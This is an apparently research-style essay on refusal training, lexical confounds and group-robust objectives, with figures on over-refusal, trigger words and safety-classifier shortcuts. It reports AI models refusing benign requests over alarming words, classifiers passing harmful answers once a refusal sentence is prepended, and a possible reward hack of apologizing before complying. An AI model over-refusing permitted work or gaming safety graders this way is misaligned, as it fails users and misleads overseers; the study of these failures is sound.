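# Group-robust training objectives for refusal learning with lexical confounds

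## How refusal training can teach a model to react to words

Refusal training teaches a language model, mostly by example, to decline requests that would help someone do harm. If a word such as "kill" appears almost only in the harmful requests, the model can get nearly every training example right by reacting to the word and ignoring what the user wants. Machine-learning researchers call such a link a spurious correlation. To counter it, they have designed group-robust training objectives, which focus on the kinds of example a model handles worst rather than on its average performance. Most of that work concerns image and text classifiers, and few people have tried the objectives on refusals.

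### How developers train refusals

A language model comes out of pretraining as a predictor of text, with no settled habit of refusing. Developers usually begin to build that habit with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model practises reproducing answers that someone has already written. They pair harmful prompts with polite refusals and mix these pairs into a much larger set of ordinary requests with helpful answers. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, follow a well-known recipe of this sort: 20,000 ordinary pairs, plus 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers that the model GPT-4o wrote. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is

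$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of its target answer, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $N$ is the number of prompt-answer pairs. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each next token of the target. The formula has no term for harm, so under this loss a refusal is a string of tokens that should follow some prompts and not others.

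Minimizing an average loss like this one is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Each prompt has roughly the same weight, so a kind of prompt that makes up 1% of the data makes up about 1% of the objective. Some developers adjust the weights. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the loss on harmful prompts by a number α and the loss on benign prompts by 1 − α. This sets the balance between refusing and answering, but it doesn't distinguish benign prompts that contain an alarming word from those that don't.

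Preference optimization often comes next. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The better answer is the refusal if the prompt is harmful and the helpful answer if it is benign. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to such comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and learns from the pairs "with a classification objective" (*RISA*, 2026). In the open model Olmo 3, three safety datasets supply about 110,000 of the 2.1 million SFT examples and about 27,000 of the 150,000 preference pairs, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

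The remaining method is reinforcement learning with a safety reward. The model writes its own answers, a judge (usually another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe answer to a harmful prompt earns up to 1.5 points. An answer to a sensitive but benign prompt earns up to 0.5 for safety and another 1.0 if it complies rather than refuses. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with separate instructions for harmful and benign prompts. It trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the batch's average. The "group" in GRPO refers to this batch of answers, not to the groups of prompts discussed below.

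Some developers no longer reward refusal as such. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so that a partial but harmless answer can do well. OpenAI made this change partly because refusal training was brittle. Its earlier model o3, trained to refuse, gave full firing-circuit calculations for a pyrotechnic charge when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a prompt asking for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

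All of these methods have to manage both over-refusal, where the model refuses a benign request, and missed refusal, where it complies with a harmful one. The evaluations in *Olmo 3* (2025) count both errors, and reducing one tends to increase the other. When Lu and colleagues applied their recipe to three small open models, the two larger ones resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusals of benign look-alikes rose above 20%. The same trade-off appeared in a much more recent training run, even though its developers mixed harmless, grey-area and harmful tasks to limit both errors. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the SFT model and cut compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, but a later training stage partly reversed both changes.

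### Lexical confounds

"How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine question about stopping a program, while "How do I kill my neighbour?" is a request for help with murder. Both use the verb "kill", and if that verb occurs mainly in harmful requests, the training data contain a lexical confound, which is a link between wording and the refusal label that holds in the data but does not define harm. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name "kill", "destroy" and "attack" as verbs that mostly accompany refusals in training corpora, in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*. A trigger word is a word or phrase that raises the chance of refusal whatever the request's intent.

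Trigger words don't have to sound dangerous. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. The request is harmful because the testimonials are fake, but training associates the whole prompt with refusal, including the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". A list of risky words would probably not include those phrases.

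Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign, and some prompts of each kind contain a particular trigger word. The presence or absence of the word is an attribute, a labelled surface property of a prompt. A group is all the prompts that share one intent label and one attribute value, so this dataset has four groups. Suppose also that the model has learned to refuse every prompt that contains the word and comply with the rest.

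| Group | Prompts | What the word rule does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the word | 4,500 | Refuses | 100% |
| Harmful, without the word | 500 | Complies (missed refusal) | 0% |
| Benign, with the word | 100 | Refuses (over-refusal) | 0% |
| Benign, without the word | 4,900 | Complies | 100% |

The word rule is right 94% of the time on average, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is zero. Suppose a second model classifies requests by intent, imperfectly, and gets 90% right in every group. Its average and worst-group accuracy are then both 90%, but a developer who compares the two by their averages will ship the word rule because its average is four points higher.

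### Why training prefers the word

Part of the reason is statistical and would hold even for a perfect optimizer. Suppose a model has both signals, the word and the 90%-reliable reading of intent, and the reading errs equally often with and without the word. Among the invented prompts that contain the word, harmful ones outnumber benign ones 45 to 1. A reading of "benign" cuts those odds by a factor of nine, to 5 to 1, so refusing is still more likely to be correct. Among prompts without the word, benign ones outnumber harmful ones 9.8 to 1, and even after a reading of "harmful", a prompt is very slightly more likely to be benign. The most accurate way to combine the signals is to follow the word whenever they disagree, which produces the same decisions as the word rule. When the word is present, a reading of "benign" makes answering the better choice only if the reading is right more than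 97.8% of the time.

A network could in principle learn to recognize intent, but gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step, tends to pick up simple features first. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves, for an idealized classifier, that a spurious feature's influence early in training grows in proportion to its correlation with the label. If that feature is also less noisy than the true one, the network may never learn the true one from the majority groups.

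*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the mechanism. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to the model's error on it. Once the model gets most examples right using a quickly learned feature, little gradient remains for learning other features. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a network classified points in a plane. When a slight shift let one coordinate alone separate the two classes, the network ignored the other coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer did not change this.

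In the invented dataset, the starvation is only partial. A model that uses only the word's presence does best by refusing with probability 97.8% when the word is present and 9.3% when it is absent. The total pull towards using intent is then about 22% of its level when the model gave every prompt a 50% chance of refusal. Half of the remaining pull comes from the 600 prompts that break the rule, and a large network can remove that half too by memorizing those prompts individually.

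*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes the same preference in terms of description length. It treats a learner as choosing the rule that minimises the bits needed to state the rule plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on $N$ examples. A more complex rule wins only when the bits it saves per example, multiplied by $N$, exceed the extra bits needed to state it. The word leaves about 0.31 bits of uncertainty per invented prompt, so over 10,000 prompts a flawless intent rule wins if it takes less than about 3,100 extra bits to state. More data raises that limit, as long as exceptions remain equally frequent. In the paper's experiments on coloured handwritten digits, models switched between rules as predicted, but a digit's shape is far easier to learn than a user's intent.

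Evidence from refusal training itself also supports this, though it is incomplete. Lu and colleagues measured how strongly a training step on one prompt changes the model's output on another. The effect between harmful prompts and benign look-alikes was strong and stayed strong throughout fine-tuning, so training the model to refuse the harmful prompts also pushed it toward refusing the benign ones. They used only 25 prompts of each kind.

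Liu and colleagues saw three phases in a reinforcement-learning run. For about 40 steps, the model seemed to tie safe answers to the formatting of the prompt. Then, until about step 100, over-refusal kept rising although the reward was already near its maximum, which they interpret as a shift to trigger words. After that, the training signal faded. This fits how GRPO works, because when every sampled answer to a prompt earns the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the reward. The same happens with a benign prompt that the model refuses in every sample. However, the benign prompts that Liu and colleagues describe in their training pool are ones that their remedy adds. If the standard run had few or none, refusing everything would have earned the maximum reward, and its over-refusal is weaker evidence that the model learned a rule about words in particular.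 They offer the link to gradient starvation as an intuition, not a theorem.

The wording of the target answers also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models on the same 256 safety prompts but varied the answers. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones, when the answers were a stock refusal sentence followed by an explanation, and with 71% when they were the explanation alone. Removing the stock sentence left compliance with harmful prompts at 2% on one benchmark and raised it from 2% to 6% on another. A stock sentence is the same for every harmful prompt, so a model can produce it without representing what was wrong with any of them. Compliance with the safe prompts was 80% when the explanations named the objectionable act and 66% when they were generic.

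### The case for group-robust training

If averaging the training loss lets a model neglect small groups, we could stop averaging, but this helps with refusals only if four premises hold.

1. Refusals do follow wording. If a model already judges intent, there is no neglected group to rescue. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports effects word by word, and Liu and colleagues found a model that refused harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones with the same sensitive vocabulary.

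2. Someone can label the relevant groups. Every training prompt needs an intent label and an attribute value, and the attribute has to be the one that actually misleads the model. A word list will find "kill". It won't find "Can you help me" unless somebody already suspects the phrase.

3. Given the labels, the objective shifts the model towards intent. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss of the worst group, while invariance penalties punish a model for behaving differently across parts of the data where the word and the label are linked to different degrees. Either might succeed on paper while the model merely memorizes the 100 awkward benign prompts, or swaps one trigger word for another that nobody labelled.

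4. The objective does this better than tuned ERM, that is, ordinary training whose hyperparameters and stopping point have had an equally thorough search. Kim and Kim's result is a reason for doubt, since they reduced over-refusal a good deal by rewriting the answers and left the average loss alone. A team that can find the 100 benign prompts containing the word can also write a few thousand more.

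## Evidence that refusals and safety classifiers follow wording

It is hard to test whether refusals follow wording. If a model stops refusing after we change one word in a prompt, that word may have triggered the refusal, or the change may have altered what the prompt asks for. The most thorough attempt so far is *Which Words a Model Fears*, a November 2026 study of eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen3.5, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. It measures refusals directly, but in finished chat models, so it doesn't compare training methods.

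### What one word does to a refusal

Inserting a harm-related word that had nothing to do with the request made models refuse more often. On 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B answered at least a fifth of the time, one such word at the end of the prompt raised its refusal rate by 30 percentage points, and one in the middle raised it by 18. On 130 prompts that all eight models had sometimes answered, a word at the end raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model.

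They then looked for a common cause inside the models. A model represents a prompt as hidden states, which are long vectors of numbers, and the states just before the answer begins have a strong influence on whether it refuses. The researchers took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each pairing a harm word with a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They appended each word to each prompt $p$ and recorded the difference between the two hidden states $h$:

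$$D_{p,w} = h(p + w_{\text{harm}}) - h(p + w_{\text{neutral}})$$

The subtraction cancels the prompt's content and the effect of adding any word at all. The average of these differences, $\mu$, is the direction in which harm words generally push the model. In Qwen3.5-4B, this shared push made up 30% of the differences' squared length, and the part specific to each word made up 15%. Another 32% depended on the prompt, so the same words have quite different effects in different requests.

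The direction also affects refusal. Adding 1.5 times $\mu$ to the hidden states of an unaltered prompt raised refusal by 4 to 39 points across the models. When a harm word had raised refusal, subtracting the same amount lowered it by 9 to 28 points. Random directions of equal length changed refusal by at most 2 points.

With the direction fixed, they could score a whole vocabulary. They appended each of 71,583 words $v$ to 48 benign prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused, and measured how far the hidden state moved:

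$$s(v) = \frac{1}{48}\sum_{p}\frac{\langle h(p+v)-h(p),\ \hat{\mu}\rangle}{\sigma}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is $\mu$ scaled to length one, the angle brackets measure movement along it, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that measure over a benchmark's prompts. A positive score means the word pushes the model towards refusing. Sexual terms, slurs and the names of violent crimes score highest. "Bomb" is at the 97th percentile and "hack" at the 99th. Words for a style of writing, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", score lowest. Educational, professional and fictional terms that the researchers had picked by hand as reassuring had no clear effect.

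The scores predict behaviour on new prompts. Words from the bottom 1% lowered Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate by 16.5 points and words from the top 1% raised it by 36.7. In the other seven models, each with its own scores, refusal rates with the top and bottom words differed by 32 to 71 points. The rankings differ a good deal between models, although 60 words are in the top 1% for all eight.

### Whether the word changed the request

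These effects are large, but models still respond to the meaning of an appended word. Ten high-scoring words, added to ordinary requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. In 98.6% of those refusals, the model addressed the word as part of what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a birthday speech and ends with "pornographic" has arguably asked for a different speech. Similarly, appending "poetic" led the model to answer in a poetic style. Because an appended word may change the apparent intent, a refusal that follows it doesn't prove that the word triggers refusal regardless of its meaning.

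Replacing a word with a synonym is a better test. The researchers took benign prompts that most of the models refused and replaced the highest-scoring content word with a harmless-sounding synonym, which lowered refusal by 5 to 29 points. Replacing a word with a score near zero lowered it by only 1 to 5 points. Most of the reduction came from removing the high-scoring word rather than from the choice of synonym, since a random synonym lowered refusal nearly as much as the lowest-scoring one.

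However, many of these synonyms were not very close. Two language models not involved in writing them classified only 33% and 53% of the rewritten prompts as the same request. When both models classified a rewrite as the same request, refusal still fell by 5 to 20 points. I would put most weight on that range, although the prompts come from a set chosen because models refuse them. On the safe prompts of XSTest, an easier benchmark, the synonyms lowered refusal by 1 to 13 points.

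Replacing words in harmful prompts with synonyms also lowered refusal rates, by 8 to 23 points, or by 1 to 10 points where both judges agreed that the request was unchanged. If a refusal disappears when the user picks a different noun, it depended partly on the original noun, even if refusing was correct.

Unlike the word rule in the invented dataset above, the models seem to combine word and context, but they seem to give the word too much weight in requests that already sound sensitive. XSTest contains safe and harmful prompts that share the word "kill". A randomly chosen harmful prompt from this set scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen safe one in 94% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model. A word's score also depends on the prompt around it. When the scan was repeated on plain benign prompts, "bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th and "shoot" from the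 91st to the 25th.

Two studies examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. Qwen3.5-4B attended no more to a harm word than to its neutral counterpart. In three older models, Wang and colleagues found similar attention to verbs in safe, harmful, and alarming but benign prompts. Attention to the noun, such as "process" in "kill a background process", did differ, and was lowest in the alarming but benign prompts. Strengthening that attention did not fix the refusals, so the low attention may be a symptom of the problem. In both studies, the models attend to the alarming word normally, and the error arises in how they use it afterwards.

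*Which Words a Model Fears* does not establish where the sensitivity comes from. The study did not track any model through refusal training, so some of the sensitivity may date from pretraining, where slurs and crime words also tend to appear in harmful contexts. This matters for group-robust objectives because they correct an association in the data they are applied to. If the model learned the association earlier, balancing the refusal data might still help, but it would have to undo something the model had already learned.

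### A confound in the data for safety classifiers

Safety classifiers are separate models that developers place around a language model to flag harmful prompts or answers. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted how often refusals are labelled "unharmful" in two datasets that developers use to train these classifiers. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals. All of these refusals are labelled "unharmful", so the group of harmful answers that contain a refusal is empty. In GR-Train, that group contains 114 of the 19,750 refusals.

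The gap arises because such datasets usually take their safe answers from models that refuse and their harmful answers from models without safety training. Real models sometimes apologize and then give the instructions anyway, but the data contain almost no examples of this.

Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers and changed nothing else. The table shows the share of 282 harmful answers that a classifier originally flagged but passed as harmless when at least one of three refusal sentences was added. The control sentences included "The capital of France is Paris."

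| Classifier | Training data | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Without an apology at the start, WildGuard-7B caught only 67.4% of the 282 answers, so adding one undid more than half of its correct verdicts. Putting a refusal at the end also had an effect, flipping the verdict on 59.4% of all harmful answers in a second test set.

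The Aegis2 dataset includes 5,200 extra safe answers that explain a danger, offer an alternative or steer the conversation elsewhere. Because many of its safe answers contain no stock refusal, the refusal sentence is a less useful clue for a classifier trained on it. For the two classifiers trained on this kind of data, adding a refusal sentence had barely more effect than adding any other text. This suggests that changing the data might help without changing the training objective, but it wasn't a controlled experiment, because the classifiers differ in more than their data and nobody trained the same one with and without such answers.

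WildGuard-7B also responds to a fairly complete expression of refusal rather than to single words, so a list of suspicious words would miss the shortcut. The fragment "fulfill your request" flipped nothing, "I apologize" flipped 7.1%, and the whole sentence "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" flipped 37.7%.

This confound affects how answers are judged. It doesn't show that models refuse prompts because of their wording, but it could affect refusal training indirectly. If a developer uses such a classifier to score answers during reinforcement learning, a model could get a higher safety score by apologizing before it complies.

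### Planted correlations in post-training

Neither study compares training methods. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad, on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. None of its tasks involves refusing harmful requests. In each dataset, either 10% or 90% of the examples carried a planted spurious pattern. In one arithmetic dataset, for instance, the preferred solutions contained the words "the", "number" or "in", and the rejected ones didn't.

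The table gives accuracy on the real task, averaged over the three models, with 10% and then 90% of the training examples affected.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: fixed words in good answers | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: every correct result between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions on a document: fixed words in good answers | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
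| Questions on a document: a date in good answers | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions on a document: answers late in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions on a document: "no answer" as the good answer | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Following instructions: a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

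In two further instruction tasks, accuracy stayed below 14% whatever the method.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in arithmetic and SFT is stronger on documents. That fits the performance levels, but the change from 10% to 90% is closer to what robustness means. By that measure, DPO held up best, never losing more than 3 points, and SFT dropped the most. However, the researchers trained SFT for three passes over the data and DPO for only one, and they used a learning rate for SFT nearly seven times DPO's. DPO may have resisted the planted patterns because it changed the models less. Without a comparison at 0%, we also can't tell how much of the gap in arithmetic comes from spurious correlations.

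The planted words, which most resemble a lexical confound, lowered scores by less than a point with any method. I don't find this very reassuring, because a model that learns to put "number" into every solution can still get the sum right, so the test hardly penalizes the shortcut. A model that refuses whenever it sees "kill", however, wrongly refuses benign prompts that contain the word. SFT lost 36 points on the pattern closest to over-refusal, where the preferred response is "no answer". That result has a simpler explanation than wording, since a model that has mostly seen non-answers will tend not to answer.

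### Whether over-refusal has shrunk

Work on over-refusal often uses three public benchmarks, which measure slightly different things. XSTest tests whether a model can tell 250 safe prompts, written by hand to sound dangerous, from 200 contrasting harmful ones. OR-Bench is larger, with about 80,000 generated prompts that look toxic but are supposed to be benign, including a hard subset of 1,319. It also has 655 toxic prompts, which show whether a model has simply stopped refusing. FalseReject is mainly a training resource. It pairs alarming but harmless requests with answers that reason about the context, so it tests whether a model can learn to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

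Frontier developers now report very little over-refusal on their own tests. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers benign prompts on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model refused none of them without a system prompt and 0.34% with the claude.ai system prompt. In the same two settings, Claude Opus 5 refused 0.09% and 0.47%, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% and 1.54%. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card, gives 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.06% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic updates its prompts between cards, so small differences across cards are weak evidence of differences between models.

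Part of this progress came with more missed refusals. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.7% of harmful requests, compared with 96.3% for Opus 5 and 96.9% for Fable 5. Anthropic attributes most of the gap with Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for injection but then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic's graders count that response as a failure, though many people who work in harm reduction would not consider it one.

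A refusal rate near zero on these prompts is also weak evidence about trigger words, because Anthropic chose the prompts for their sensitive subjects rather than for misleading language, as in XSTest and OR-Bench. Qwen3.5-4B, a small but recent model, refused 88.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. Over-refusal has therefore become rare in Anthropic's own tests but remains common in small open models on prompts built to provoke it. Comparable word-level tests of the largest closed models would be more informative than either figure.

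Some of the problem has also moved from the model to the classifiers around it. The figures above leave out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), estimated that the safeguards of the earlier Fable 5 fired on about 5% of a user's ordinary queries and sent them to a weaker model. Fable 5 itself refused 0.01% of benign prompts in Anthropic's test. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers block less defensive coding work than Fable 5's did, but still more than Opus 5's.

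### Policy and ambiguity as other explanations

Many of those blocks are deliberate. Anthropic blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs because attackers do this more often than defenders, though it acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for it. It also accepts extra false alarms as a safety margin while it improves the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, and vetted organizations can apply for the version with looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Two people can therefore send identical words and get different treatment because one of them has been vetted, an intended difference that better training on wording will not remove.

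A system prompt can also change a model's refusal behavior without changing its parameters. The website's system prompt raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses from 94.7% to 99.5% and its over-refusal rate from zero to 0.34%.

It is hard to tell whether a model refuses a prompt because of its wording or because the prompt is ambiguous, since the benchmarks' labels are themselves judgements. Qwen3.5-4B refused about 1,170 of the 1,319 prompts labelled benign in OR-Bench's hard subset. *Which Words a Model Fears* kept only the refused prompts that also passed a check for harmlessness, which left 476. Some of the others may be ambiguous or harmful, but the check doesn't establish this because it may itself have reacted to alarming words.

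Words can also be good evidence of intent. Deleting phrases such as "what steps" or "without getting caught" from benign prompts lowered refusal rates by 4 to 50 points, depending on the model. "What steps" looks like a trigger, similar to the "Can you help me" that Xue and colleagues describe, but a sensible person would notice "without getting caught". For about a quarter of the harmful prompts in the synonym experiment, every substitute also had a harmful association, because the original word, such as "bomb", named the harm.

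Neither policy nor ambiguity explains why a synonym changes the outcome when two judges agree that the request is the same. A rule about a topic should treat both versions alike, and an ambiguous request should stay ambiguous. The 5 to 20 points from the synonym experiment are therefore the best available estimate of how much wording alone contributes, for small open models and prompts that such models tend to refuse. This effect is large enough to make the premise credible in that setting, but well below the 88.6% that a raw benchmark score would suggest.

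## What the groups are and who would have to label them

Group-robust objectives act only on distinctions that someone has annotated in the data, and each type needs different annotations. Group DRO needs every prompt assigned to a group. Invariance penalties need the data divided into environments that differ in how strongly wording is linked to the label. Consistency penalties need pairs of prompts that are versions of the same request, and they penalize the model for treating the two differently.

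### Three kinds of annotation

Here are all three annotations on six invented prompts, with the word "kill" as the attribute.

| Prompt | Group | Environment | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a frozen Python process? | Benign, with "kill" | User questions | A |
| How do I stop a frozen Python process? | Benign, without | Red-team set | A |
| How do I kill my neighbour and get away with it? | Harmful, with "kill" | Red-team set | B |
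| How do I end my neighbour's life and get away with it? | Harmful, without | User questions | B |
| How do I kill the weeds in my lawn? | Benign, with "kill" | User questions | C |
| How do I clear the weeds from my lawn? | Benign, without | Red-team set | C |

Assigning a prompt to a group requires deciding whether it contains a word such as "kill" and whether its intent is harmful. Software can check for the word, but a person or a model has to judge the intent. Neither decision helps unless someone has already chosen that word as the attribute.

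An environment label records only where a prompt came from. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, define an environment as a subset of data with its own generating process. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) both use such labels. In the red-team set above, "kill" appears only in the one harmful prompt, while among the user questions it appears only in the two benign ones. A model that relies on the word does well in one environment and badly in the other, so the penalty can detect this reliance even though nobody named the word. If a developer shuffled the six prompts so that "kill" predicted harm equally well in both halves, the penalty could not detect it. The prompts in each environment also still need correct target answers, which require a judgement of intent.

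A pair label marks two prompts as making the same request. The penalty compares the model's behaviour on the two prompts, so it needs neither a named trigger word nor an intent label. The ordinary part of the loss still has to teach the model the right answer to at least one of them. It is difficult to decide whether two prompts make the same request, and many of the rewrites in the synonym experiment described above changed the request. A wrong pair harms training because it teaches the model to treat two different requests alike.

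*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a malicious and a dual-use version of one task, where dual-use means having both legitimate and harmful applications. Each dual-use version also has four paraphrases, which a consistency penalty could pair. The penalty must not pair the benign version with the malicious one, however similar they look. Averaged over 20 models, 25% of the paraphrase sets drew a mixture of safe and unsafe answers. This figure measures whether answers were safe, not whether models refused. Some of the mixture may come from random sampling or from the automatic grader, whose harm scores were least accurate on dual-use prompts.

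### Choosing attributes

An attribute is worth labelling if it accompanies refusals in the training data but doesn't make a request harmful. Besides trigger words, the obvious candidates are topic, sentence form, prompt template, language, and fictional or professional framing. Software can label the language, the template and any word on a list, and can label sentence form, such as "How do I" or "Write a", with little more effort. Labelling topic and framing takes judgement. A developer may also refuse some topics on purpose, in which case the topic is part of the policy and not a confound.

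The word rankings in *Which Words a Model Fears* differ between models, so a word list compiled for one model will partly miss the triggers of another.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful data on several attributes at once in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. They measured refusals directly, though in finished models that are now old (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B). Their 2,390 prompts come from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers, so every refusal is an over-refusal. They labelled the prompts with keyword rules. Models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. Models also refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorization (for instance, that the user was on the defending team) and 11.6% of those that didn't.

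Campbell and colleagues did not match the prompts with and without alarming words, so part of that gap may reflect what the students were asking for. Refusal was 43.8% for system hardening and zero for log analysis. They did rewrite prompts to test authorization. Removing the authorization statement from refused prompts lowered refusal on those tasks from 21.8% to 13.7%, although models sometimes answer a refused prompt on a second try even when it is unchanged.

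The keyword labels also missed most of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained a listed word, and that nearly nine in ten refusals were of prompts without one. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse and scored them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt ranks above a randomly chosen answered one. Classifiers using labels for alarming words and authorization scored 0.57, hardly better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Those using embeddings, numerical summaries of the whole prompt, scored 0.83. Group DRO with these keyword groups would have had little effect on most of the refusals.

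### How groups multiply and thin out

Adding more attributes is the natural response, but each binary attribute doubles the number of groups. With a set of intent labels $\mathcal{Y}$ and attributes $\mathcal{A}_1, \dots, \mathcal{A}_k$, the number of groups is

$$|\mathcal{Y}| \times \prod_{i=1}^{k} |\mathcal{A}_i|$$

so two intents and five binary attributes give $2 \times 2^5 = 64$. If dual-use becomes a third intent label, there are 96.

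The prompts are spread unevenly over these groups. The invented dataset of 10,000 prompts had 100 benign prompts with the trigger word, and four more yes-or-no attributes split those 100 into 16 groups of about six on average. If each of the four attributes applies to one prompt in five, independently of the others, the rarest group has an expected size of 0.16 prompts. That group is probably empty, and training can't put more weight on a group with no prompts.

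Splitting the competition data by only two attributes already produces a very small group. Models refused 50.0% of the prompts that had both an alarming word and a mention of authorization, the highest rate in the study. But the published percentages imply that this group contains only about ten prompts, which is too few to say much about how the two attributes interact.

A developer can avoid some of this by crossing each attribute with intent separately. Five binary attributes then give 20 overlapping groups, with each prompt belonging to five of them, and the objective can still minimize the loss on the worst group. However, averaging over these larger groups may hide a problem confined to a combination of attributes, such as an alarming word plus a claim of authorization.

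### Words that are evidence of harm

"Kill" has been a clean example so far because its harmless uses are so common. "Untraceable" is a harder case because, although journalists and novelists use it, a request for an untraceable weapon or payment is more likely to be harmful than the same request without the word. Calling the word spurious and training the model to ignore it would throw away information that a careful human reader would use.

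Some people want refusal policy to use such information openly. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose rating each request partly by how often legitimate users make it, since rare requests are more likely to be malicious. In one of their examples, a user asks a model to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and clear the logs. Their experts rated this as something defenders seldom need.

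A better aim than ignoring the word is to make the model's error rates the same with and without it, within each intent. Writing $R$ for a refusal, $Y$ for intent and $A$ for the presence of the word, the aim is

$$P(R \mid Y=y, A=1) = P(R \mid Y=y, A=0) \quad \text{for } y = \text{benign and } y = \text{harmful}$$

This is quite different from refusing at the same rate with and without the word, which would be

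$$P(R \mid A=1) = P(R \mid A=0)$$

Suppose 1,000 prompts contain "untraceable" and 800 of them are harmful, while 9,000 prompts don't contain it and 900 of those are harmful. Suppose also that a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones, whatever the wording. It meets the first condition exactly, but it refuses 73% of the prompts with the word and 13.5% of those without it. Lowering the 73% to 13.5% would mean answering at least 83% of the harmful prompts with the word, and raising the 13.5% to 73% would mean refusing at least 70% of the benign prompts without it.

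In the dataset of 10,000 prompts, a model that judges intent equally reliably across groups has an average accuracy four points lower than the word rule, provided that users resemble the training data. Choosing that model makes sense if over-refusing a small group of users matters more than those four points, or if the word will appear in harmless requests more often after release than it did in training.

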